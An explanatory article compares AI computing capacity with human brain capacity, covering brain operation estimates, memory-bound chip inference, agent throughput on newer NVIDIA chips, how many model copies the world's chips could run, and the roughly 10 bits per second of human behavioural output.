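AI can do so much with so little hardware partly because the human total counts everything brains do, including sleeping, walking and watching television. If 3.6 billion people work 40 hours a week, paid work takes up about 10% of all the hours that human brains run. If ten million of those people are researchers, research takes up 0.03%. Even these shares overstate how much brain capacity goes into work, because a brain at work also spends effort on seeing, sitting upright and unrelated thoughts.

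With the middle brain estimate, the hardware equivalents are much smaller than the human total:

| Brain activity counted | Operations per second | H100e needed | When AI chips reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1.2 million | 2023 |
| All paid work | 8.6 × 10^23 | 430 million | 2029 at 2.5-fold growth a year, 2031 at tenfold in five years |
| Everything | 8.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 billion | 2031 or 2036 |

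The first row shows that matching hardware isn't enough. By the end of 2023, companies had bought more computing than the brains of all the world's researchers provide at work, on the middle estimate, but the AI of 2023 could not do most of their jobs because it lacked the software. The model that proved the Navier–Stokes result came less than three years later.

Copying increases the advantage of machines. Training a mathematician takes more than twenty years and nobody can copy the result, whereas a company can load one good mathematical model onto every chip it owns. Human brains have far more total capacity by the middle estimate, but only a tiny fraction of people know enough to work on the Navier–Stokes equations. Copies of one model probably have less varied ideas than the same number of people, so 10,000 copies may be worth fewer than 10,000 mathematicians.

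### Chips that wait for their memory

Peak operations per second can also make machines look more capable than they are. Sevilla shows why with a calculation for Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model in May 2026 by Epoch AI's index. Its trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes when stored in 4 bits each, and the chips have to read all of them from memory to write one token. This takes a rack of 72 GB200s, one version of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, at least 0.87 milliseconds, even with only one user.

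The rack can write a token for many other users during the same reading. If each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, keeping the arithmetic circuits fully busy takes about 870 simultaneous users. Sevilla compared this calculation with 111 real test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed.

The number of users can greatly change a machine's output without changing its rated operations per second. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of a rack of NVIDIA's Rubin chips. With five requests at once, the rack generated 804 tokens per second. With 1,536, it generated almost 49,000, or 61 times as many, though each user received text at a fifth of the speed.

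Newer chips have also improved faster at running agents than at arithmetic. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays real coding-agent sessions to measure how many agents a machine can run at once without becoming too slow. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300, a newer Blackwell version, and 1.4 for the older H200. The GB300 therefore runs 41 times as many agents, but does only about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. According to NVIDIA, the test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model. A model this large leaves a small server little memory for the agents' text, which probably explains part of the gap. 4-bit arithmetic and faster connections between chips also help.

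Epoch AI has built an index to measure this kind of progress. As Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, the index adds memory and communication between chips to the usual count of operations per second, and scores each chip relative to a GB300. Combining these scores with chip sales, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On average, each unit of 8-bit computing capacity therefore became about 1.8 times as good at running agents.

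If that capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would multiply by ten every 18 months. This growth is unlikely to last, because much of it comes from replacing chips that were poorly suited to agents. Sevilla expects the capacity to run a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with his estimate for arithmetic. His reason is that memory speed is growing faster and should eventually stop being the bottleneck.

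### How many copies could the world's chips run?

Counting copies of an actual model avoids the brain estimate altogether. The calculation below starts from Sevilla's estimate of how many tokens per second the world's Blackwell chips could write with Kimi K2.6. A copy here means one continuous session that writes 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Sevilla thought users would accept. (Many sessions share one set of parameters in memory.)

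copies = tokens written per second by all chips / 35

At the end of 2025, the world had about 3.4 million Blackwell chips, with 40% of all AI computing capacity. The column for December 2026 applies Sevilla's growth rate for 11 months, which multiplies the number of copies by about three:

| Tokens read and written per request | Tokens written per second, end of 2025 | Copies, end of 2025 | Copies, early December 2026 | Peak 8-bit operations per second for each copy |
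|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 1.8 billion | 3 × 10^13 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 530 million | 9 × 10^13 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 44 million | 1.1 × 10^15 |

The hardware each copy takes up varies fortyfold with the amount of text it works with. Agents that write software often work with very long texts, so the last row is the closest to a digital worker. Each copy in that row takes up about as much hardware as the middle estimate for one brain. This match is a coincidence, since the figures for the same model in the other rows are much lower.

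These totals assume that every Blackwell chip runs only this model, day and night, but many chips train models, run other programs or are idle between users' requests. On the other hand, the totals leave out Google's and Amazon's chips and NVIDIA's older ones, and they count only copies that are writing all the time. The Blackwell chips of 2025 had enough memory to hold about 170 million of the longest sessions, 12 times as many as they could serve at full speed, so more agents could run if some were waiting for a program to finish.

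Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, reach similar numbers with a different method. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of agents each chip could run. That hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Since an agent can work 168 hours a week, they would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

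The most capable models need more hardware. Li and Bye estimate that roughly 33 million to 170 million agents using them could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. The United States, by comparison, has about 100 million knowledge workers. But these figures compare only hours, and an hour of an agent's work can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

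There may not be enough paying work for all this hardware. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of it, serving customers at current prices, would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

### Ten bits per second

Machines and people could also be compared by their output. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. For example, a fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and well-compressed English takes about one bit per character. Zheng and Meister get similar rates for other skills, such as memorising cards and playing fast video games. The senses take in about a billion bits per second,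 100 million times as much.

This rate limits how quickly people can act on their thoughts or communicate them, but it doesn't limit how much computing goes into those thoughts. A chess player who considers 30 possible moves for ten minutes and picks one produces about five bits. A computer that runs for a month to answer a yes-or-no question produces one bit. The brain could perform 10^13 or 10^18 operations per second and still produce 10 bits per second, so the result doesn't favour any of the brain estimates. It does suggest that a machine might replace a person at some tasks without repeating most of what the brain does.

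A model that writes 35 tokens per second produces about 140 characters per second, or 140 bits at one bit per character, which is 14 times the human rate of 10 bits per second. At the end of 2025, the world's Blackwell chips could have written about 8 × 10^10 bits per second with the shortest requests in the table, almost the same as 8.3 billion people at the human rate. With the longest requests, the chips could have written only 2% as much.

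Actual use was much lower than the highest figure. Sevilla cites an estimate that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens per second, including input. If the models generated one token for every eight tokens of input, they produced about 2 × 10^9 bits per second, less than 3% of what humanity could produce at that rate.
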